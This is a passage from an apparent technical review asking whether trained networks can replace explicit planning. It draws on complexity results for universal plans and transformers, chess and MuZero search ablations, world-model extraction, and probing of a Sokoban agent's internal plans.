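Bart Selman proved one such result about universal plans that always reach the goal in the fewest possible actions. According to *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom), Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if such plans had polynomial size. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of increasingly hard problems, and a collapse would mean that the sequence stops growing. Most theorists believe it never does, so small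 universal plans of this kind almost certainly don't exist.

Selman's result holds even for block-stacking problems. It doesn't conflict with Chapman's program Blockhead, which builds the right stack but doesn't try to use the fewest moves. A tiny rule can solve these puzzles, but probably no small rule can find the shortest solution every time.

Jonsson and Backstrom (1996) dropped the requirement of a shortest solution and asked only that the universal plan eventually reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They proved that even such a plan cannot both have polynomial size and choose each action in polynomial time, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

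Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of n switches satisfies every condition on a list, such as "switch 1 is up, or switch 4 is down, or switch 7 is up". In the planning problem, the agent sets switches and ticks off each condition that its settings satisfy. No action undoes an earlier one, so the agent finishes within 8n<sup>3</sup> + 2n actions or gets stuck. A small, fast universal plan would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which theorists think is impossible. The solutions are short, so the hard part is choosing the right actions.

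The theorem covers any mechanism, including a planner. Jonsson and Backstrom show that either limit alone is easy to meet. A complete table, arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions, gives each answer quickly but can be exponentially large. A planner that computes a shortest plan at every step and takes the plan's first action needs little memory and, unlike the table, can spend longer on hard cases, but it can take exponential time.

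If this planner didn't have to find a *shortest* plan, the robot might need to commit to its first plan to reach its goal. Suppose the delivery robot can hand over its parcel at any time, but its planner sometimes adds a pointless step. When the hall lamp is on, the plan is to switch it off before handing over the parcel. When the lamp is off, the plan is to switch it on first. Either plan will deliver the parcel if the robot keeps to it, but a robot that replans after every action will switch the lamp on and off forever. Jonsson and Backstrom give an abstract version of this example.

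A universal plan can partly avoid these limits by making random choices. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) proves that, for a restricted class of planning problems that is as hard as the general case, such plans can be small, choose each action quickly, and still satisfy a probabilistic standard of completeness. Since each choice is quick, hard problems presumably require the agent to take more actions before it succeeds. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot with a limited battery. In experiments, neither the paper's randomised planner nor a standard deterministic one was consistently faster.

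### How many steps fit into one pass

A network may be large enough for a task but still have too few sequential steps to complete it. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all parts of the input at once but needs the previous layer's output. A 32-layer transformer can therefore solve a problem in one pass only if the work fits into about 32 rounds of parallel calculation. Widening the layers allows more work in each round but doesn't add rounds.

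Complexity theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC<sup>0</sup>. A problem belongs to TC<sup>0</sup> if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length, and each gate may check whether most of its inputs are on. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in this class. The class includes many useful calculations, such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists.

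Planning probably lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. The simplest case is directed reachability, which asks whether a route exists from one room to another through one-way doors. Theorists believe this problem is outside TC<sup>0</sup> but haven't proved it. General planning is much harder. Jonsson and Backstrom note that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Theorists have proved that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can't solve it, at least when one simple procedure can generate the circuits for every input length.

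These limits concern what happens as problems grow without end. On problems of ordinary size, a little extra depth can help a lot. Suppose a building has 1,024 rooms. Given a list of which rooms are one door apart, a network can find all pairs that are two doors apart by looking for a room in between. Each further round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover every possible route, and twenty would be enough for about a million rooms. Each round takes a great deal of parallel work, around a billion checks for the smaller building.

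The limit also applies only if the map is part of the input. A network that always works in the same building, with doors that never change, could store the next turn for each pair of rooms. For 1,024 rooms, it would need about a million entries but no route-finding. The difficulty arises when the doors change or the building is new to the network.

Written reasoning also adds steps, because a language model feeds each token it generates back into its input. A 32-layer model that writes 500 tokens can carry out up to 16,000 layers of calculation in sequence. A model could list the rooms next to its starting point, then the rooms next to those, and continue until it found the destination. This takes at most 1,024 room names and far less parallel work than the doubling method. A transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can in principle carry out any calculation that an ordinary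 program can finish in polynomial time. If P and PSPACE are different, as most theorists believe, that is still not enough to solve PSPACE-complete planning problems in general.

A model that writes out possible routes and compares them before moving is planning explicitly, even without a separate planner. The depth results are a good argument that some tasks need more sequential computation than one short pass allows, but a weaker argument for a separate planner, because a deeper network, or one that runs the same layers repeatedly, could also supply the extra steps.

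*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), claims a much stricter limit. It presents a proof that a transformer's accuracy has a ceiling beyond a certain number of reasoning steps, however it is trained. The thesis calculates that number from the network's number of layers and width, and reports values between 19 and 31 for twelve transformers. Further training on optimal-length solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

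If this is right, a model may be able to write a long chain of reasoning in principle but make too many errors along the way for the result to be reliable. The claim comes from a single thesis and needs independent confirmation. Even if it holds, scale could still help, because a larger network has more layers or more width and could reach the limit later. As practical support, the thesis cites a software benchmark on which tool-using systems got better results at lower cost than the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. But those models date from 2025, and the benchmark shows an advantage for tools, not specifically for planning.

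### Simple rules with complicated best responses

Some environments are much easier to predict than to act in. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one to show how large the difference can be. The state is a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The next state is

$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = 2s + 2^{-H} \bmod 1$$

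where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the point. H measures roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and equals 1/(1 − γ) for a discount γ.

In binary, doubling the state moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first. The agent earns one point whenever the first digit of the state is 1. Action 1 also adds a 1 in the H-th place of the next state and slightly reduces the reward.

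With H = 4 and the state 0.10010, action 0 leads to 0.0010 and action 1 leads to 0.0011. The extra 1 will reach the first place after three more steps and earn a point. With a discount of 0.75, that point is worth about 0.32 now, while the charge for action 1 is about 0.21, so action 1 is better. If the state's fifth digit had been 1, the next state would already have had a 1 in its fourth place, and action 0 would have been better. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

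As s rises from 0 to 1, that digit keeps switching between 0 and 1. The best policy has 32 intervals when H is 4 and 2,097,152 when H is 20. The rules for the next state have at most three straight-line pieces per action, whatever H is. The networks in the proof also compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and a network with one hidden layer of d units has at most d + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy made of straight-line pieces needs exponentially many of them, as H grows, to earn even 92% of the best possible reward. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't produce that many.

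Planning reduces the size of the network required. If an agent knows the rules, looks k steps ahead, and uses a stored value estimate for everything beyond, it can act perfectly with an estimate of only 2<sup>H−k+1</sup> pieces. With H = 20 and k = 10, that is 2,048 pieces. But looking further ahead takes more time. With two actions, a simple search over ten steps compares 1,024 sequences, and each further step doubles that number while halving the number of pieces needed.

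When H is 20, the best policy earns about 13.2 points on average, and even an agent that always takes action 0 earns 10, or 76% of that. The theorem proves that small, shallow networks earn less than 92% of the best policy's reward, which is a real but moderate loss.

The size of network needed also depends heavily on how the network receives the state. If the sensors delivered the binary digits separately, the network could read digit H + 1 and choose correctly with almost no computation. Depth also helps, because a network with H narrow layers can produce exponentially many pieces. Dong and colleagues tried a deep network that imitated the planner's repeated calculation and found it hard to train, even in a toy environment, so a network may be able to represent a good policy that training doesn't find.

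To check whether the effect depends on such a careful construction, they also generated 1,000 random environments with ten steps to act and rules made of at most four straight-line pieces. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they designed the random rules to fluctuate more, 68.7% of the best policies had more than 1,000 pieces. In one of these environments, a standard learning method failed to reach near-optimal reward with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. Adding three steps of planning with a learned model brought the reward close to the optimum.

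Evidence from more realistic tasks suggests that a large enough network can do well without planning. Dong and colleagues looked at simulated tasks that included a walking humanoid and a robot hand turning a cube. They found no task where a large enough network couldn't represent a policy as good as the best known. Planning made learning faster, but it didn't improve the final result once the network had enough experience. They also point out that a policy can be simpler than a model of its environment, because the environment may contain details that are very hard to predict and have no effect on reward. For example, a complete world model would have to predict the pattern of rain on a window, which a policy can ignore.

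### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

The preceding proofs concern what a network can represent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that performs well on many goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. Its policy takes the goal and what has happened so far as input, and always gives the same action for the same input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charging point", or a choice between several sequences.

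The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent achieves a goal with probability p, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)p. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time wherever the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then use the policy alone to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

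$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the delivery robot, suppose P is the 30% chance that somebody answers the bell.

| Sub-goals the agent can handle (n) | Permitted shortfall (δ) | Largest error in the 30% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 21.6 percentage points |
| 101 | 0.1 | 6.8 percentage points |
| 101 | 0.5 | 9.2 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 0.5 | 2.9 percentage points |

Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals, but that model may miss rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for an event with a 1% chance is about 1.5 percentage points, so the model may give the event zero probability.

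The observer extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot will ring a bell ten times, with a 30% chance of an answer each time. It can aim either for at most r answers or for more than r, and its actions reveal which it has chosen. An ideal robot picks whichever is more likely. With r = 2, it should aim for more than two answers, because the chance of two or fewer is only 38%. With r = 3, it should aim for at most three, because the chance of that is 65%. The observer can infer from the switch between r = 2 and r = 3 that the probability of an answer is between about 27% and 36%. More rings give a narrower range.

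Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This is strong evidence that agents with many long-term goals must learn how the world works, which Brooks had hoped robots could avoid. It doesn't apply to a program like Blockhead, which does only one kind of task. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model of the world. It only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, and we can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from its choices. The theorem also leaves open what an agent must learn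 if, like most robots, it can see only part of its surroundings.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans. The robot could make all its choices about the bell from a table, with "more than r" written beside values of r from 0 to 2 and "at most r" beside 3 to 9. An observer could read the probability from that table as easily as from a planner, though nothing in the table simulates a ring. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy contains a model but make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan.

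### Structured tasks, approximate answers and internal planning

Real tasks have far more structure than the worst cases in these proofs. Ginsberg used chess as an example of a problem with no compact universal plan, because moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. But the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues plays strongly without generating future positions, which shows that a network can compress much more of chess than Ginsberg expected. It doesn't refute his claim about a plan that is right in every position, because the network makes some mistakes that search would avoid.

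Accepting approximate answers makes little difference if the task has no structure. If the 20-door robot may take the wrong action in 10% of situations, the same counting method still gives a minimum of about 17,000 gates for a typical plan, compared with 31,000 when no mistakes are allowed. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of doors. Accepting imperfect answers can make a very large difference in a structured task. Blockhead needs only 152 gates to choose its actions because its solutions don't have to be the shortest. Whether a network can replace a planner therefore depends on how regular the task is and which mistakes are acceptable, and the theorems don't determine either for a particular warehouse or hospital.

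A compact network might also succeed because it plans internally. The ten-round method for finding routes through 1,024 rooms could run inside the layers of a transformer, with no separate planner or written text, and the network would look like any other policy from the outside. Proofs about a network's size or depth can't show whether it plans this way or uses learned shortcuts, because they limit what it can compute without specifying how. Jonsson and Backstrom's result still applies to internal planning, since it covers everything that is both small and fast. On the hardest planning problems, the network would still need more time or memory as the problems grew.

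## Games and simulated control with the planner removed

Some game-playing programs can choose a move either by searching or by using the output of a trained network directly. Because both versions use the same network, researchers can attribute most of the difference in performance to the search. In simulated control tasks, such as balancing a jointed body or playing a video game, researchers can also remove planning from training.

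### How Monte Carlo tree search works

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with a neural network guiding a Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and a value, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program repeats four steps, and each repetition is one simulation:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves through the tree it has built so far, taking the move with the highest score each time.
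2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds that position.
3. The network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves available there.
4. The program passes the value back along the path, reversing its sign at each move because the players alternate. It updates the average value and the number of visits for every move on the way.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the score of move a in position s as

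$$Q(s,a) + 1.5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average value found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits.

In the following example, the program has run 16 simulations:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
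|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a pawn | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Protect the king | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Advance a pawn | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Without search, the program would win the pawn, because the network gives that move the highest probability. But the program has found strong replies to it in the simulations, so its average value is now lower than that of protecting the king. The next simulation will therefore start with the king move. If the averages stay the same, the king move will eventually have the most visits, and the program will normally play it. This search is explicit planning, and a programmer can give it more or less time by changing the number of simulations.

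### The same network with and without search

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated 100 higher should score about 64% of the points, and one rated 400 higher about 91%.

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design. Both programs played in three versions. The first played the network's most probable move. The second used the network to evaluate the position after each legal move and chose the move that left the opponent worst off. The third ran 400 simulations.

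| Program | Most probable move | Best position one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Removing the search cost Leela 566 points, which means the searching version should score about 96% against the network alone. AlphaZero lost 693 points.

The middle version plans explicitly, one step ahead, because it generates possible futures and compares them, although researchers often describe it as searchless. It scored 126 points higher for Leela and 215 higher for AlphaZero than playing the most probable move. Some of that gain may come from using a different output of the network. Even so, most of the benefit of search came from looking more than one move ahead.

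### Moving the search into training

The same tournament included the networks that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to predict Stockfish's judgements. The training data contained about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games. The networks' ratings rose with size, from 2025 for the smallest, with 9 million parameters, to 2259 for one with 136 million and 2299 for one with 270 million.

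Larger networks clearly played better. The first increase in size added about 60 rating points per doubling and the second about 40, though the margins of error are too wide to show that progress was slowing. Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, was rated 2711. If each further doubling added 40 points, a network would have to be about a thousand times larger to match it. This is only a rough guide because the extrapolation is so long, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would close the gap.

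Among networks with the same number of parameters, accuracy on chess puzzles was 55% with two layers, 81% with 16, and 80% with 32. This fits the argument that a network needs enough sequential steps. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, so the result doesn't show that further depth is useless.

A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to produce the training data. Much of the planning was therefore done during training instead of during the game.

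The trained network still struggled to finish games it was winning. In one position, it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it chose the longer route because both had the highest possible score. Either plan wins if followed through, but the network chooses each move with no record of its earlier ones, so it may alternate between the plans and complete neither, like the robot that switched the hall lamp on and off.

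Ruoss and colleagues solved this problem with Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. When the network's five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, their program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. So even this player relied on search to stay consistent in won positions.

### Stronger searchless networks

Better design has since made networks stronger without making them larger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) treat each of the 64 squares as a separate input and let the network adjust how strongly squares influence one another according to the position. Their 191-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2374 by playing its most probable move and 2466 by comparing positions one move ahead, on a scale that fixes the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. When playing its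 most probable move, it used about 56 times less computation per move than the older network.

This network also learned from search, since its training games came from a version of Leela that examined 600 positions before each move. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of this teacher mattered far more than the type of network guiding its search.

They then compared the new network with an older Leela network of almost the same size. The new one was 278 points stronger without search, but only a little over 100 points stronger inside the full engine. This suggests that search compensates for some of a weaker network's mistakes, and that a better network gains less from it. The true difference may be smaller than these figures imply, because strong engines draw many games, which brings their ratings closer together. Search still made the new network much stronger,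 and the full engine won three online tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started from the same network and tried to improve its play without search. A network that imitates a searching player may choose moves that work well only if the player can search again next turn. They therefore had the network play against itself without search and trained it on the outcomes. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points. Miłosz and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many versions probably exaggerates even this small gain.

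They also measured how often the original network could carry out a forced checkmate:

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The decline is only partly due to longer checkmates requiring more correct moves. The network solves 77.2% of four-move checkmates. A five-move checkmate becomes a four-move one after the right first move, so if the two sets of positions are otherwise similar, the network must find that first move about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives about 99% for the first move of a two-move checkmate. So the network is much worse at finding a winning move when the win is further away, even though there is some evidence that networks like this one look ahead internally.

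A short search might correct many of the original network's mistakes. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the winning move was its second most probable, so a search of only the top two moves would have included it.

Puzzle scores are a poor guide to overall strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network only on puzzles, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points.

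### How much search is worth doing

Braun measured the effect of search over a much wider range of simulations per move. He tested a network of 6.3 million parameters, which he had trained from scratch in two and a half days through self-play with search.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
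| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred simulations added almost six times as many points as the last 90,000. The last tenfold increase still helps, since its 137-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 69%. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the extra seconds matter. The two largest settings also examined several positions at once to save time, which can make a search less efficient and may partly explain the diminishing returns.

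Braun also trained a network with about 470,000 parameters to imitate the larger one. The small network reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, close to the larger network's 2,925 with 1,000 simulations. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the larger network needed about a seventh as much to play at least as well. A bigger network can therefore replace a lot of search, but it also plays better with search.

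These ratings aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Braun's scale comes from matches against an older version of Stockfish, which he restricted to a fixed number of positions per move. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2299 against other programs on the chess site Lichess, but 2895 against people there. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites another list, on which Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 in April 2026. We therefore can't conclude that Braun's program, at 3251, is stronger than the version of Leela that Ruoss and colleagues rated at 2858.

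### Unusual positions

A network might play well in familiar positions but badly in strange ones, where a search program can still work out the consequences of each move. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this by training a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They first removed from the training data every position that could arise only after a pawn had been promoted, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on such positions and on others it could not have seen in training.

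| Type of position | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting position (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Nothing prevented the network from choosing an illegal move, so the first column shows that it had learned the rules well enough to apply them to strange boards. Its choice of moves suffered much more than its grasp of the rules. The low agreement with Stockfish in the third row is less serious than it looks, because a starting position offers many reasonable moves and the network usually found one of them. On a board with 15 knights, many moves may also win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't always a mistake.

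The puzzle results were more encouraging. The network completely solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of those with unusual combinations of pieces. In full games of chess variants, it was weaker than programs that search, but it did better against people.

One of the variants, Horde, also shows a limitation of planners. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The standard version of Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to pursue checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues used a version that supports Horde's rules. A search program can handle a new position without further training, but someone has to program in a new goal.

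### Exchanging search for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much computation to choose a move.

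Take a program that examines 64 positions per move. With ten times the training, it would need to examine only about four. It could stop searching altogether, and examine just one, with about 34 times the original training:

$$10^{\log 64 / \log 15} \approx 34$$

Whether this saves computation overall depends on how many moves the program will make. One of Jones's networks uses about 500,000 arithmetic operations to evaluate a position, so examining one position instead of 64 saves 31.5 million operations per move. If the original training took 10<sup>15</sup> operations, multiplying it by 34 adds 3.3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Assuming that the network stays the same size, the program would have to make about a billion moves to save as many operations as the extra training used. The extra training would therefore reduce total computation for a service that will play a hundred million games, but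 not for a program that will play a hundred.

Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions for every position that might come up.

Jones's networks learned by playing games in which they searched 64 positions per move, so more training also involved more search. His exchange rate therefore doesn't compare planning with planning-free learning.

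The training needed also rises steeply with the size of the task. Each time Jones made the board one row and one column larger, perfect play required about seven times as much training computation. If that continued beyond the sizes he tested, going from 9 × 9 to 13 × 13 would take about 2,400 times as much.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also reports that strength grows predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports Jones's findings about training, but not his exchange rate. Chess is unlikely to have a single rate, because each tenfold increase in Braun's search gained fewer points than the one before.

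### Removing planning from training

AlphaZero and Stockfish start with the exact rules of their game. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model and plans with it. In Pac-Man, for example, the model predicts only the rewards, the value of each situation and which actions look promising, so it doesn't have to predict the picture on the screen. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, notes that earlier agents with learned models had done worse on Atari games than well-tuned agents without any model. MuZero showed that planning with a learned model could work in such games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits it with influencing later work on random environments and complicated sets of actions.

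In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed different parts of MuZero's planning to find out which mattered. Their eight tasks included two Atari games, box-pushing puzzles, Go on a 9 × 9 board and control of three simulated bodies. MuZero normally uses planning to choose actions during training, to produce better targets for the network to learn from, and to choose actions in the final test.

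Three of the reduced versions of MuZero acted directly on the network's output in the final test, so they differed only in how much they planned during training. On the scale below, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

| Use of search during training | Median score |
|---|---|
| None beyond looking one step ahead to produce learning targets | 46.7% |
| Full search to produce learning targets | 68.5% |
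| Full search to choose actions | 66.7% |

This tests planning in training much better than the chess networks do. Search helped by giving the network better answers to imitate. It also chose better actions, which led the agent into situations that were more useful to learn from, such as the second room of a game, which an agent that always dies in the first room never sees.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning was most useful during learning. But less planning may only have slowed learning, as it did in the maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Every version had the same fixed number of learning steps, and the researchers had chosen the training settings to suit the full MuZero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reduced versions could have caught up with more training or different settings.

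The planning usually didn't have to be deep. Networks that learned from a search only two steps deep did surprisingly well, even in Go. Simple searches also worked as well as complicated ones, except on the hardest reasoning tasks. A shallow search can be good enough to teach a network even though a deeper one still finds better moves during a game, so these results are consistent with Braun's finding that a program kept improving up to 100,000 simulations.

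Planning helped less in new situations than its supporters often claim. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on mazes they hadn't seen. With a good enough model, planning compensated for small differences between the training and test mazes, but it didn't produce strong performance by itself. Like a policy, a learned model can be wrong in mazes it wasn't trained on.

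Hamrick and colleagues also compare planning at decision time with background planning, in which an agent learns from imagined experience and then acts on its policy alone. An agent trained this way needs less real practice, but its policy is as likely to fail in unfamiliar situations as one learned without a model. Planning at decision time adapts more quickly, but may not look far enough ahead when rewards are rare or the task needs long-term strategy. MuZero combines the two by using its policy to guide its search and then training the policy on the results.

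### Planning only when the policy is uncertain

An agent could also act on its policy in familiar situations and plan in unfamiliar ones. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a separate network to make that choice in five simulated tasks, including mazes and pushing boxes. The network chooses either the policy's next action, which is available immediately, or a plan of a chosen length, which takes time to produce. If it chooses a plan, the agent carries out the whole plan without reconsidering.

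The switching network's choice depends partly on how uncertain the policy is. Labiosa and Hanna measured this uncertainty by training several copies of the policy and comparing their outputs, for example by measuring how much the copies disagreed in tasks with continuous movements. The network also receives the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all these inputs.

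Each action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead takes a further αk, where a larger α means a slower planner. If a goal is 12 steps away and α is 0.5, planning the whole route takes 6 units and walking it takes 12, for a total of 18. In a familiar maze, the policy alone would also take the shortest route and would arrive after 12 units. In an unfamiliar one, it might wander for 30, so planning would be better. But if α were 2, planning and walking would take 36 units, which is longer than wandering.

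The agents that learned to switch reached their goals sooner than those that always planned or always followed the policy. In another experiment, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the policy on the planner's solutions. As the policy improved, the agent used the planner less and eventually relied only on the policy.

This supports the view that learning can replace planning at decision time once an agent has enough experience of a fixed set of tasks. It also suggests that an agent that keeps meeting new tasks would still need the planner. But the experiment may overstate how dependable planning is elsewhere, because its planner gave near-optimal actions in every state, familiar or not. Labiosa and Hanna cite evidence that learned models generalize better to new situations than policies do, but Hamrick's maze results show that such models have limits too.

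The method also fails if all the copies of the policy make the same confident mistake.

### What games and simulators provide

Exact rules especially help planners. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead may misjudge who is winning, but it will always have the pieces in the right places. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a ten-step prediction is entirely correct about 90% of the time, and a 50-step prediction only about 61%. MuZero reduces this problem by predicting only what matters for its decisions, but it still has to learn those predictions from experience.

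Fast, cheap practice helps both learned policies and planners that learn their models. Braun's program played 3.25 million games in two and a half days, on hardware that cost $43.20 to rent. A physical robot that made one delivery every ten minutes would need about 62 years to make as many attempts. Chess networks can also learn from Stockfish, which can evaluate any number of positions, but most tasks have no comparable expert.

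The board also shows nearly everything a player needs to know. One exception is the earlier positions, which matter because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues received only the current position, so they couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier one. The researchers had to add a separate check, which still couldn't plan ahead to avoid such a draw. A delivery robot lacks far more information, such as which doors have closed on the floor above.

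A chess position also stays the same while the program thinks, whereas a lift may break down while a robot plans.

Results from games may not show whether a planner or a learned policy would work better for a delivery robot in a new building, because the robot has neither the exact map that would help a planner nor the millions of practice runs that would help a policy.

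## What happens inside trained networks and practised people

Training may store good responses in a network's weights, or it may teach the network to plan. To find out which, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute when turning an observation into an action.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers read future actions from the activations with a probe, a simple model that they train separately from the network. A probe usually computes a score for each possible action by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a network steers the delivery robot, and two of its activations are 3 and 1 as the robot leaves the mailroom. A probe might score "left at the lift" as twice the first activation minus the second, which is 5, and "right at the lift" as twice the second minus the first, which is −1. It therefore predicts a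 left turn. If such predictions are usually correct, the activations contain information about the turn before the robot makes it.

The network may not use that information, though. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always produces the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them.

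A stronger test is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Adding the weights for a right turn (−1 and 2) to the robot's activations changes them to 2 and 3. The score for left then falls to 1, and the score for right rises to 4. If the robot now turns right, these activations influence its route.

A network that passes both tests holds a plan, but this doesn't show that it searched among several.

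### A network that learned to solve box puzzles

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from one move to the next, to play Sokoban. Its three layers run three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. The network learned from rewards, without a model of the game or a planning procedure.

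After a billion steps of practice, the network solved 99% of new puzzles from the easiest set. Three networks with structures designed for planning solved 84%, 57% and 56%. Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle. This gave the network more time to compute and raised its success rate on harder puzzles by about 5%.

The network's activations have the same layout as the board, with a group of numbers for each square. A recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of the easiest puzzles and did no better with extra time.

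Larger networks also generalised better to unfamiliar puzzles. When Guez and colleagues trained a small version on only 10,000 puzzles, it did 33.5 percentage points worse on new puzzles than on those it had trained on. For the full version, the difference was 6.5 points. But the full version also does more sequential computation before each move, so extra parameters may not explain the whole improvement.

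On the hardest puzzles, a version of the learned policy with nine separate layers solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94% but took ten hours. The two systems used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

### Finding the plan inside the network

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour that a large collection of heuristics might also produce. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look inside a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe received only 32 activations, from the matching place in the network, but predicted far better than probes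 that received the board itself.

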